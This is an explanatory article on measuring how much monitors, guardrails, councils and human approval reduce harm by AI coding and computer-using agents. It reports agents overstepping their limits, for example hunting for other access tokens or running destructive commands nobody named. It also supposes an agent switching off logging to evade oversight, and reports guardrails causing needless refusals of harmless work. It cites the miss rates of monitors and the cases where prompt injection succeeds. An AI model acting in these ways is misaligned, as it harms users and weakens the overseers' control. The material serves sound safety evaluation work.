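# Measuring how much safety monitors, guardrails and councils add to an AI agent

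## Agents, overseers and the quantity to be measured

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by operating software with little human help. It may run commands, edit files, send messages or fill in forms. It can also delete the wrong files or pay the wrong person, so developers add safeguards. A second model may read each action before it takes effect, several models may vote on it, or a person may have to approve it. These safeguards, together called the agent's *oversight architecture*, are now ordinary parts of commercial products. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that automated review of actions is the standard setting for the company's coding agent on its individual and team plans.

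The value of an oversight architecture is the harm it prevents that the agent alone would not have avoided, weighed against the good work it wrongly stops. Published evaluations often report how reliably a safeguard recognises bad actions, which is easier to measure but can differ widely from that value.

### Agents and tool calls

The software developer Simon Willison defines an agent as a model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes the loop as planning, acting, observing the result, adjusting and repeating. It divides an agent into four components. The model supplies the reasoning, and the harness holds the instructions and limits the model works under. The tools are the services the model can use, such as email or an expense system. The environment is where the agent runs, including the files and networks it can reach.

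A *tool call* is text in which the model asks to use a tool. The harness executes the request and returns the outcome to the model as new input. For example, an agent filing receipts from a business trip reads each photo, extracts the amount and the vendor, and asks the harness to submit the expense. Nothing reaches the company's system until the harness acts, and most oversight uses the gap between the request and its execution. A *proposal* is an action that the agent asks to take, before anything has decided whether to allow it. An *episode* is one complete run of an agent on one task.

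### Where the overseers act

A *monitor* is a model or program that reads the agent's actions or reasoning and scores or flags them. A *gate* turns a rule or a score into a decision: allow the action, refuse it, end the run or ask a human. Without a gate, a monitor changes nothing during the episode. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) uses *guardrail* for an overseer that evaluates proposed behaviour before execution, so in practice the word usually covers a monitor and a gate together. A *council* is a set of models that judge the same action and combine their verdicts. The rule for combining verdicts affects which actions are stopped. In the system *MAS-Guard* (2026) describes, the most restrictive verdict wins, so one objection can stop an action that a majority vote would allow.

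Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes how such parts work together in one episode. When the agent reads a file or a web page, a probe scans the content for planted instructions and attaches a warning if it finds signs of them. When the agent proposes an action, fixed rules allow low-risk kinds, such as searching text or editing files inside the project. Riskier actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, which is the monitor here. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. A fast pass, tuned to err toward blocking, flags suspicious actions, and a slower pass with written reasoning re-examines only those. If the slower pass also decides against the action, the gate refuses it and returns the reason to the agent, which may look for a safer way. After three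 refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user to step in.

A human can take the classifier's place, as in Claude Code's manual mode, where the user approves commands and file changes one at a time. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of these prompts and that people stop paying close attention as the prompts accumulate. The 93% alone does not prove inattention, since most proposed actions are harmless and should be approved.

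Designs also differ in what happens after a refusal. In the guarded runs of Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, the agent gets two more tries from the same state, and then the episode ends as a failure. The system in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) alerts a human once the retries run out. These details help determine whether a refused agent finishes the job safely, gives up, or does the damage some other way.

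### Four sources of dangerous actions

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

- **Overeager behaviour.** The agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. After a login error, for example, it searches configuration files for some other access token.
- **Honest mistakes.** The agent misjudges what an action will affect, as when it deletes a database that it takes for a test copy and that colleagues in fact share.
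- **Prompt injection.** Planted text redirects the agent. An email in the user's inbox might contain an instruction to forward the last ten messages to a stranger.
- **A misaligned model.** The agent pursues a goal of its own. To invent a case, it might switch off logging so that nobody can see what it does next.

Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it was not seeing misaligned models in practice, and it had tuned its classifier to detect overeager behaviour and honest mistakes.

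An architecture can do well against one source of harm and poorly against another. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions but only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. In most of the overeager misses that the company examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but treated a remark such as "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as permission for a destructive command the user had never named. Any overall figure for harm prevented therefore depends on the mix of sources in the tasks used to measure it.

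### The measures

The central quantity is the *marginal benefit*:

marginal benefit = P(harm, baseline) − P(harm, with architecture)

Each P is the share of tasks that end in harm, and both systems face the same tasks. The *baseline* is the comparison system, often the same agent without oversight; a different baseline gives a different benefit. The *risk ratio* uses the same two numbers:

risk ratio = P(harm, with architecture) / P(harm, baseline)

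A ratio of 1 means no effect, 0 means that no harm remains, and anything above 1 means that the architecture made matters worse.

*MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) tested a guardrail for agents that operate a phone. On 110 tasks with attacks built in, the attack fully succeeded 13 times without the guardrail and 3 times with it. That is a marginal benefit of 9.1 percentage points and a risk ratio of 0.23. It helps to report both, because a fall from 13 to 3 gives the same risk ratio in 110 tasks as in 110,000, but the benefit per task is a thousand times smaller in the larger set.

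Two further rates describe how well the architecture sorts individual actions:

miss rate = harmful actions let through / all harmful actions

false-hold rate = harmless actions held / all harmless actions

A *false hold* is a harmless action that the architecture blocks, delays or sends for review. Many papers call the miss rate the false-negative rate and the false-hold rate the false-positive rate. Lowering one tends to raise the other. Anthropic's fast pass alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and held 8.5% of 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work. Adding the slower pass lowered the false-hold rate to 0.4% and raised the miss rate to 17%.

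### Why detection is not prevention

Neither the miss rate nor the false-hold rate accounts for what would have happened without the monitor. The miss rate counts every flagged harmful proposal as a success, including those that would have come to nothing. In the phone experiment, the attack fell short of full success in 97 of the 110 tasks with no guardrail. Ordinary permission checks also block some harmful actions. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, in one set of stress conditions, the model Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82% of cases but achieved one in only 41%, because the environment's own checks stopped the rest. If a monitor flagged every attempt, about half of its flags would be for violations that those checks would have stopped anyway.

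A guardrail's effect also depends on what the agent does after a refusal. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) followed episodes past the refusal, using a guardrail called AttriGuard and tasks in which outside text contradicted the user. The guardrail blocked 13 unauthorized proposals, and in 12 of those episodes the agent then did what the user had asked. It also blocked nine legitimate proposals, and in all nine the user never got the result. The guardrail's log alone shows 22 blocks of the same kind. A refused agent may also cause harm by another route, even though the log records a success.

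*OSGuard* shows that a guardrail can label most actions correctly yet prevent few unsafe outcomes. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan first tested guardrails on 324 single actions by a computer-using agent, and the best one labelled 79.9% correctly. They then used that guardrail with an agent on 45 full tasks in which a tempting shortcut would cause damage. Unsafe completions fell from 17 tasks (37.8%) to 15 (33.3%). Part of the gap arises because these tasks involve harder cases, since no guardrail did well on single actions drawn from tasks of this type. That is also a reason to distrust a score averaged over easier actions.

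A guardrail can also perform better in live episodes than a test of its blocking decisions suggests. In a separate test on constructed cases, Ahad and colleagues found that AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of authorized actions and only 36.3% of matched unauthorized ones. In the live episodes with contradictory text, unauthorized outcomes fell from 17 of 70 runs to 2 of 70 with AttriGuard. The two tests used different cases, so the results do not strictly conflict, but anyone who had read only the blocking results would have rejected a guardrail that helped in the live episodes.

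Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) give the underlying reason in *Calibration Is Not Control*. A failure score estimates how likely the agent is to fail if it continues. The value of intervening is the difference between the outcome with the intervention and the outcome without it, and the score covers only the second. They replayed agents to the same point in a simulated household task and tried each option from there. Among the points with a failure score above 0.7, handing over to an expert was the best choice in 46% and quitting was best in 48%. Recalibrating the score cannot separate these cases, because it leaves their order unchanged.

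Intervention can even make an agent worse at its job. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a critic model with an AUROC of 0.94, meaning that it rates a randomly chosen failing case as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one 94% of the time. When the critic's alarms made one agent undo its last step and try again, the agent's success on a question-answering benchmark dropped from 64% to 38%. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they tested failure monitors on simulated robots. Five measures of detection and timing favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 verdicts, but the monitors did not reduce the cost of finishing the task, relative to never intervening, in any of 15 comparisons. Both studies concern failed tasks rather than harm, so they are relevant to the logic of intervention but provide little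 evidence of how much harm a safety monitor prevents.

### Prevented, remaining and introduced harm

The remedy is to record each task's outcome under both systems. Harm that occurs only at baseline is *prevented*, harm that occurs under both systems is *remaining*, and harm that occurs only with oversight is *introduced*. The fourth possible outcome is no harm under either system. Oversight can introduce harm in several ways. For example, a refusal in the middle of a database migration can leave the data half moved, and an agent blocked from its first approach may pick a worse one.

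In an invented example, an agent working alone causes harm in 40 of 1,000 tasks. With oversight, 30 of those 40 end safely, but 2 tasks that were safe without oversight end in harm.

| | No harm with oversight | Harm with oversight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm at baseline** | 30 (prevented) | 10 (remaining) | 40 |
| **No harm at baseline** | 958 (safe either way) | 2 (introduced) | 960 |
| **Total** | 988 | 12 | 1,000 |

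The harm rate falls from 4.0% to 1.2%, so the marginal benefit is 2.8 percentage points and the risk ratio is 12/40, or 0.30. The 10 remaining harms count on both sides of the subtraction and cancel, which leaves a simpler form:

marginal benefit = (prevented − introduced) / number of tasks = (30 − 2) / 1,000

The result depends only on the 32 tasks whose outcomes differ between the two systems, called *discordant pairs*. The full table is still worth printing because an architecture that prevented all 40 harms and introduced 12 new ones would have the same benefit and risk ratio, but an operator might feel very differently about it.

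False holds need a separate count, because the table still counts a task as harmless when oversight interrupts it needlessly. Suppose each task's outcome depends on one proposal, and the architecture wrongly holds 48 of the 960 harmless proposals, a false-hold rate of 5%. Whether 28 fewer harms are worth 48 interruptions depends on how serious the harms and interruptions are.

The monitor's miss rate in this example could be anywhere up to 25%. If it flagged 36 of the 40 harmful proposals, its miss rate was 10%. Four harms then came from proposals it missed, and six came from tasks in which the agent was refused but caused the harm another way. A developer could truthfully advertise 90% detection while the system lowers harm by 70%.

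Vasudev and colleagues use the same kind of table for task failures, and their formula carries over to harm. Let p be the baseline harm rate, r the share of baseline harms that oversight prevents, and d the share of safe tasks in which it introduces harm. Then

marginal benefit = p·r − (1 − p)·d

In the example, p is 0.04, r is 0.75 and d is 2/960, or about 0.002, which again gives a benefit of 0.028. The benefit turns negative when p falls below d/(r + d), here about 0.0028. So if a better agent caused harm in fewer than about 3 tasks in 1,000, and r and d did not change, the same architecture would do more harm than good. But r and d may well change with the agent. In experiments by Vasudev and colleagues, both rates depended heavily on which agent received the intervention.

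*AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2026) includes a real table of this kind. Its guardrail is a set of written rules that a coding agent loads before it acts, with no gate to enforce them. Dai and Wang ran 100 tasks, each with a planted trap, three times with the rules and three times without, and human reviewers looked for abnormal behaviour such as unsafe commands or invented results. Abnormal behaviour appeared only without the rules in 41 tasks, only with them in 3, under both conditions in 33, and under neither in 23. The marginal benefit is 38 percentage points counted by task and 42.3 counted by run. The three tasks that got worse may reflect chance, since an agent rarely behaves identically twice. However, the reviewers, who could tell which runs had the rules, traced a loss of safety to the guardrail itself in 7 of the 300 guarded runs.

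## Choosing what the overseen agent is compared with

The marginal benefit depends on the baseline as much as on the architecture. Anthropic acknowledged this in March 2026 about its own classifier, which lets through 17% of overeager actions. The classifier is a large improvement for someone who had switched off permission prompts altogether, but Anthropic called it "arguably a regression" for someone who had been reading every command carefully.

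Five baselines are worth considering, and each answers a different question:

| Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The agent with no oversight | How much harm does the architecture prevent, compared with letting the agent run freely? |
| The agent with safety instructions in its prompt | How much does enforcement add to asking the agent to behave? |
| Human approval as people practise it | Is the architecture better than the reviewers it would replace? |
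| One agent with the same extra computing, told to check itself | Does a separate overseer help, or would any extra computing do? |
| The existing safeguards without the new layer | Is this layer worth adding to what already runs? |

The relevant baseline for deciding whether to install an oversight architecture is whatever would run if it weren't installed. An agent with no oversight is the easiest baseline to set up and usually makes the architecture look best.

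### The unguarded agent and the instructed agent

*AIRGuard* (2026) includes both of these baselines in one experiment. Before each tool call runs, AIRGuard checks whether the user's task authorises it. With GPT-5.4-mini as the agent, attacks succeeded on 22% of malicious tasks with no defence, on 17% when the prompt contained the guard's policy, and on 4% when the guard enforced it. The marginal benefit of enforcement is therefore 18 percentage points compared with the unguarded agent and 13 compared with the agent that had the policy in its prompt. The agent completed 86% of harmless tasks with or without the policy in its prompt, but only 75% when the guard enforced it.

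Instructions can matter far more than that. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested six models on requests for data they were not allowed to fetch, in fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals. Three sentences telling the model to check its authority before using a tool raised the share of runs with no forbidden call from 31% to 73% for GPT-5.2, and from 80% to 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For GPT-5.2, a guardrail that blocked every forbidden call would therefore show a benefit of 69 percentage points over the uninstructed agent but only 27 over the instructed one. A prompt that urged the model to use its tools freely lowered GPT-5.2's share to 16%, so an evaluator who used that prompt as the baseline could report a benefit of 84 points for the same guardrail.

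In *GuardianAgentBench*, by contrast, safety instructions barely affected the strongest models. Scores rose by 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and fell by 0.3 for GPT-5.2 Pro, although the weaker DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 5.5. Guardrails added 2.8 to 7.7 points across the six models. But the benchmark scores whether the agent calls the right tools and answers correctly, and there is little reason to expect a safety reminder to improve either much.

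"The agent with no oversight" can mean several things. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 tasks involving medical records, with the safety rules in its prompt throughout. Without a guardrail, it broke at least one rule in 39% of tasks when it had generic tools for sending web requests, and in 23% when it had eight purpose-built tools. Fixed checks in code then brought violations to zero. This result was guaranteed, because the researchers counted only violations that the code could detect. The measured benefit of the checks is therefore 39 or 23 percentage points, depending on which tools the baseline agent has.

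### Equal computing and existing safeguards

A monitor or council uses extra computing that the agent could have used to check its own work, so one useful baseline is the agent alone with that extra computing. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) applied this kind of baseline to groups of models that debate an answer. It gave a single model ten times the usual output allowance and an instruction to work carefully and verify. Every model stopped before using up the allowance, so it is better to match the computing each system uses than the amount it is offered. The single model still generally did as well as the debaters, and *PACE* (2026) cites several audits with similar results. These findings all concern questions with right answers. Self-checking may work less well against harm, because an agent that has misread what the user permitted could easily misread it again.

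If a product already has safeguards, the baseline for testing a new layer should include them. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive terminal sessions start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. Someone selling an additional monitor for Claude Code should therefore compare auto mode plus the monitor with auto mode alone. A test against an agent with its permissions bypassed would credit the monitor with preventing harms that auto mode would have stopped anyway. The baseline should also include ordinary access controls.

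How much a new layer can add depends on the tasks. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests, where the user's aim was clear but the target or the risk was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the harmful actions, compared with the 17% that Anthropic reported for real overeager actions. A second layer could add a lot on tasks like these but very little in a test made up of blatant attacks.

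### Human approval as people practise it

Auto mode replaces a person clicking "approve", and Anthropic chose to compare it with someone who approves out of habit. It reported that by August 2026 users were approving 97% of permission prompts. Like the 93% from March, that figure proves little by itself. Anthropic also reported that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do object in other settings, though people can dislike a plan for many reasons besides safety.

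Users' settings are more informative. About half of active command-line users have written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Five percent of users allow any shell command, and another 43% allow everything run through a language such as Python, which in practice is almost as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts bypassed. In those sessions the classifier has no reviewer to replace, so the realistic baseline is the unguarded agent.

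Independent evidence is consistent with this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% did so. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to do this (70%) than those who had not (43%). Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to look less closely at what the agents asked to do. These are self-reports from a sample that was not meant to be representative.

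This kind of carelessness also appears in reports of real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt gave too little information, for example by showing a command but not its effect on the files.

### The study of 1,053 testers

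To measure how well people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with auto mode's on the same commands.

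The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person allowed** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Where the two disagreed, the classifier was right 800 times and the person 6 times, a difference far too large to be due to chance. If each overseer would decide the same way with the other present, adding the classifier to these reviewers would stop another 800 commands, or 76% of the total, while adding these reviewers to the classifier would stop another 6, or 0.6%.

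People also did worse later in a session. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits the loss of attention that Anthropic calls approval fatigue. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Unless the timing of that command was randomized, part of the drop could come from people who click through prompts quickly, since they reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

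The study is strong evidence that the classifier recognises blatant danger better than people who are clicking through prompts, but it does not measure how much harm either prevents compared with no oversight. The study also planted a dangerous command in every session, whereas real agents propose them much less often. At a hypothetical rate of one dangerous command per 1,000 sessions, the classifier's 75-point lead would mean less than one extra blocked command in those sessions.

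The comparison also contains no harmless commands, so it gives no false-hold rate for people or for the classifier. A gate that refused everything would have scored 100%. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) describes a browser game in which counting false holds lowers the success rate. Players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure, and some of the commands are threats. Over more than 40,000 plays, 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

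Human reviewers also look much better in the game. The average player missed one threat in three. Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, close to the classifier's 11% miss rate in Anthropic's study, although the commands were different. About a third of the commands in the game were threats, and players knew that their task was to find them. Anthropic's testers saw a single threat among routine prompts, which is more like ordinary work. But they may have been more careless than a developer whose own project was at stake.

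Anthropic published the study to support a change to its own product. Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts, but noted that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also asked for more independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about prompt injection.

Subject to those limits, the study quantifies Anthropic's remark from March. The classifier blocks 89 percentage points more of these commands than a user who has bypassed the prompts, and 75 points more than the average tester. Any reviewer who caught more than 89% would block more than the classifier does.

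Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval on harm in real use. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users may well have chosen different modes for different kinds of work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if the pipeline flagged auto mode sessions about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the two modes would have the same rate of such harm per session.

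### How a safer agent shrinks the benefit

The baseline also changes whenever the agent changes. When oversight introduces almost no harm, the formula from the previous section reduces to roughly p·r, the baseline harm rate times the share of that harm that oversight prevents. An agent that causes half as much harm then gets half the benefit from the same guardrail, even though the risk ratio is the same.

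In an airline-service test by Hong and colleagues, GPT-4o broke enforceable rules in 52% of tasks and the newer GPT-5 in 20%. The same checks in code prevented all of these violations, so changing the model alone reduced their benefit from 52 percentage points to 20.

*AIRGuard* allows the same comparison for a guard that does not stop everything. These are its results for four agents on one benchmark, DTAP-150:

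| Agent | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, with guard | Marginal benefit | Harmless tasks completed, without and with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-codex | 27% | 3% | 24 points | 90%, 78% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 22% | 4% | 18 points | 86%, 75% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 6% | 12 points | 94%, 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% | 1% | 6 points | 90%, 72% |

The guard prevents less harm when the unguarded agent has a lower rate of harm, but it still disrupts harmless tasks just as much. It prevented the least harm with Claude Sonnet 4.6, yet lowered the completion of harmless tasks by 18 points, as large a drop as with any other agent. An operator who measured the guard on an older agent and then upgraded could get a quarter of the protection with the same loss of completed harmless tasks.

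However, which agent counts as safer depends on the tasks. On a second benchmark, AgentTrap, attacks succeeded against the unguarded Sonnet in 36.3% of cases and against GPT-5.4-mini in 13.2%. AIRGuard's benefit was 30.8 points for Sonnet and 4.4 for GPT-5.4-mini. With a rival guard, ARGUS, the attack success rate fell for the other three agents, but it rose with GPT-5.4-mini, from 13.2% to 22.0%. GPT-5.4-mini's baseline was so low that a few new failures made the benefit negative.

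An agent can also get a near-perfect result with oversight when the overseer contributes very little. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test several agents on 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But when Anthropic's latest models ran with permissions bypassed and no additional safeguards, the average attack success rate was only 0.09%, so in this test auto mode could lower it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the coding tool Codex, the rate was 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with automatic review, a reduction of 13.2 points. Codex's reviewer prevented far more attacks, but the Claude system still had the lower final rate. Final rates are useful for choosing between whole systems, but deciding whether to switch on a reviewer for a given agent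 requires the difference between that agent's rates with and without it.

The share of harm that a guardrail prevents may also fall as agents improve. If they stop making the obvious mistakes first, the remaining mistakes could be the hardest for a monitor to recognise.

### Guards against failures that never happened

In the extreme case, the baseline contains none of the harm that a guard is meant to stop. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how such guards can arise in systems that use a language model to read records of an agent's work and add guards where it sees failures. They recreated this with a simple board game and a menu of four possible additions, including a guard against an illegal special move that the game's move generator could not produce.

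The researchers ran five models, with 60 runs in each condition in total. When they inserted the illegal move by hand, the models added the guard in all 60 runs. When the records contained only legal, unremarkable games, the models never added it. But when legal games happened to contain a repeated square, the models added the guard in 15 of 60 runs and cited violations that had not occurred. Repetition breaks a rule in some real board games, though not in this one. One model, glm-5.1, accounted for 11 of the 15 cases, and two models never made the mistake, so we should not expect a 25% rate from models in general.

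Any one of three changes brought the number to zero: replacing the repeated square with a pattern that resembles no familiar rule, stating that the list of rules was complete, or removing wording in the instructions that presupposed failures.

No game had a failure, with or without the unnecessary guard, so the guard's marginal benefit was zero. Someone who looked only at the guarded games would have seen no failures and could not have known this.

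Such guards can also accumulate. Wang and colleagues repeated the process over several rounds, keeping every addition that did not lower the score and never removing one. The useless guard was present in 1 of 60 runs after the first round and 11 of 60 after the fourth. They then required a model to cite a confirmed failure that its proposed guard would stop. This kept the useless guard out of all 60 runs, and the models still adopted the guards against real failures every time.

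That rule is harder to apply outside a laboratory, because the board game's code makes the failure impossible, whereas a company knows only that it has not seen the failure yet. A guard against deleting the production database may be worth having even if no baseline episode includes such a deletion. Its measured benefit would then be zero, so the company would have to justify it by estimating how likely a deletion is and how much damage it would do.

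## Running the same tasks with and without the overseer

The most direct way to measure a marginal benefit is to run the same tasks with the baseline and with the oversight architecture, then compare the results. Researchers call each set of runs an *arm* of the experiment. If the arms differ only in the overseer, any difference in harm too large to be chance must come from the overseer. Most of the effort goes into making sure nothing else differs.

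### Setting up a paired experiment

Suppose a company wants to know whether a monitor and a gate make its coding agent safer. It could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the tasks, and write down what will count as harm and as finished work before seeing any results.
2. Fix the model version and its settings, the prompts, the tools and permissions, and the version of the software that runs the agent.
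3. Run the baseline on a sample of the tasks to check that it causes some harm.
4. Run every task several times in each arm, alternating between the arms, and start each run from a fresh copy of the same files.
5. For each run, record the agent's proposals, the gate's decisions, the actions that took effect, any harm that followed, and the harmless work completed.
6. Compare the arms task by task.

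The software around the model can change how much an overseer helps. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran six coding products with the same model, GLM-5.2, and switched built-in safeguards on and off one at a time. Code checked each run for signs of a successful attack and, separately, for signs of finished work. One safeguard was a second model that reviewed the agent's requests for permission. This reviewer cut attack success from 100% of the checks to 3% in Gemini CLI, but only from 97% to 82% in Codex CLI, although both products used the same agent model and the same reviewing model. A company that tested one product with the reviewer and a different product without it could easily mistake the effect of the product for the effect of the reviewer.

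The trial run in step 3 helps avoid an experiment that cannot show anything about safety. *Jev-Guard* (2026) compared two guards with an unguarded agent and with fixed rules alone, over 512 episodes in total. The agent committed no violations with either guard, but it also committed none when unguarded, so the experiment gave no evidence that either guard improved safety. It still showed that one guard was faster, and that the agent finished 51 of 64 normal tasks with the faster guard and 57 with the other.

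Repeating each task matters because an agent may behave differently when it gets the same task twice. Alternating between runs with and without the guard also matters, because a model provider can change its service without notice. If all the baseline runs come first, such a change will look like an effect of the guard. *Agent libOS* (2026) balanced the order of its paired runs for this reason, and notes that balancing reduces order effects but cannot eliminate drift in the provider's service.

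If the tasks include attacks, the runs with and without the overseer need the same attacks. In *Agenra* (2026), fixed attacks made an unguarded Qwen agent send unauthorized messages in 15 of 20 runs. With either of two guards, it sent none. In a further test, the attacks adapted to what the agent did, so the guarded and unguarded agents faced different attacks, and the difference in their rates of unauthorized messages no longer isolated the guard's effect.

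Even with all this fixed, the agent may happen to propose a harmful action in one arm and not in the other. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, removed this variation by letting the model choose an action once and then submitting the identical request to four permission systems, with the files reset each time. This isolates how each system handles a given proposal, but it doesn't measure the system's whole effect on an episode, because a refusal changes what the agent sees next and the episodes diverge from there. To measure the marginal benefit, the company needs complete episodes in both arms.

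Freezing the request doesn't necessarily make the estimate more precise, either. If X is 1 when harm occurs at baseline and Y is 1 when it occurs with the guard, then

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2·Cov(X, Y)

Pairing helps when X and Y tend to rise and fall together, because the covariance then reduces the total. In Hagverdiyev's main experiment, the three stricter permission systems never let a harmful action through, so Y was always 0. The last two terms were therefore also 0, and pairing did not reduce the total.

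### Recording harm and finished work separately

Hagverdiyev's results also show why the company should record proposals and executed actions separately. Five small models read content with planted instructions and chose an action outside the user's task in 2,054 of 6,374 valid decisions. With broad permissions, 1,649 of these actions took effect, and the other 405 failed for unrelated reasons. The stricter systems refused all 2,054. Counting every refusal as a prevented harm would overstate the benefit of these systems by about a quarter.

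Harm and finished work need separate records too, because a safeguard can affect one without the other. These are overall results from Zhu and colleagues, as shares of the checks for each outcome:

| Safeguard | Attack success, off and on | Legitimate work done, off and on |
|---|---|---|
| Second model reviews permission requests | 95.6%, 29.2% | 95.4%, 77.1% |
| Restricted network access | 57.1%, 0.8% | 90.9%, 66.4% |
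| Read-only mode | 8.3%, 0.8% | 69.8%, 35.8% |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7%, 1.3% | 94.6%, 99.8% |

Read-only mode reduced legitimate work by 34 points and attack success by 7.5 points. The list of forbidden commands reduced attack success far more and slightly improved legitimate work, partly because some attacks had spoiled the reports the user wanted. The most extreme result came from a setting that marks a project as untrusted, which stopped Gemini CLI from starting in all 40 runs. Attack success therefore fell from 73.3% to zero, and legitimate work fell from 100% to zero.

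### AGENTGUARD: 600 runs and six kinds of effect

The AGENTGUARD evaluation by Dai and Wang follows most of these steps. Their agent was Claude Code running Claude Haiku 4.5. Each of the 600 runs started in a new container with the same copy of a software project and the same tools and permissions. The only planned difference between the arms was that the guarded agent could load a set of 15 written rules. Every task combined several legitimate steps with one trap, which could be an unsafe request, a missing file or command that might lead the agent to invent a result, or an instruction too vague to follow without asking. The rules came from failures on 282 other tasks in the same collection, so they may suit these traps better than those an agent would meet elsewhere.

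Dai and Wang recorded five outcomes, and a single run could show several of them:

| Outcome | Without rules (300 runs) | With rules (300 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal behaviour | 207 | 80 |
| Trap handled correctly | 75 | 188 |
| All feasible harmless work completed | 147 | 126 |
| Harmless work needlessly refused or abandoned | 0 | 58 |
| No abnormal behaviour, trap handled and all harmless work done | 65 | 105 |

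The combined score in the last row rose by 40 runs, even though the number of runs in which the agent completed all the harmless work fell by 21. That drop could be due to chance, but the 58 needless refusals are too many to be explained that way. Reporting only the combined score would have hidden those refusals.

Three reviewers independently examined all 600 records, including the prompts, tool calls and changed files. Where they disagreed, they went back to the evidence together and settled on one answer. They also placed each of the 300 guarded runs in one of six categories, according to what the rules had changed. With abnormal behaviour as the harm, a *safety gain* is prevented harm and a *safety loss* is introduced harm. Reviewers noted separately whether the rules had cost the agent some harmless work. The six categories fit into a grid:

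| | Harmless work preserved | Harmless work lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety gain** | 100 | 29 | 129 |
| **No effect on safety** | 139 | 25 | 164 |
| **Safety loss** | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| **Total** | 245 | 55 | 300 |

Dai and Wang summarise this as 129 beneficial effects, 139 neutral ones and 32 adverse ones. The adverse effects are the 25 runs that lost only harmless work, the 6 that lost only safety and the 1 that lost both. But 29 of the beneficial runs also lost harmless work, so 55 runs did in total, which is a more useful number than 32 for an operator who cares about productivity.

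The reviewers agreed well on these categories, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). However, they knew which runs had the rules, so they could still have shared a bias. Removing the guardrail's text from the records before review would reduce this risk. Checking the outcomes with code, as Zhu and colleagues did, would avoid it for any harm that code can detect.

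Judging whether the guard changed a particular run is harder than comparing two rates. Each guarded run has three baseline runs on the same task, and Dai and Wang do not specify how reviewers chose among them when these differed. If the unguarded agent fell into a trap only once in three attempts, a clean guarded run might well have been clean without the guard. This probably matters little here. Abnormal behaviour appeared at baseline in 74 tasks, and if all 207 abnormal baseline runs came from these tasks, the agent went wrong in 207 of 222 attempts at them. Counting abnormal runs in each arm also gives nearly the same result as judging runs individually. The guarded arm had 127 fewer abnormal runs, and reviewers found 122 more safety gains than losses. However, both figures depend on the same reviewers.

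### Guards that change actions more than outcomes

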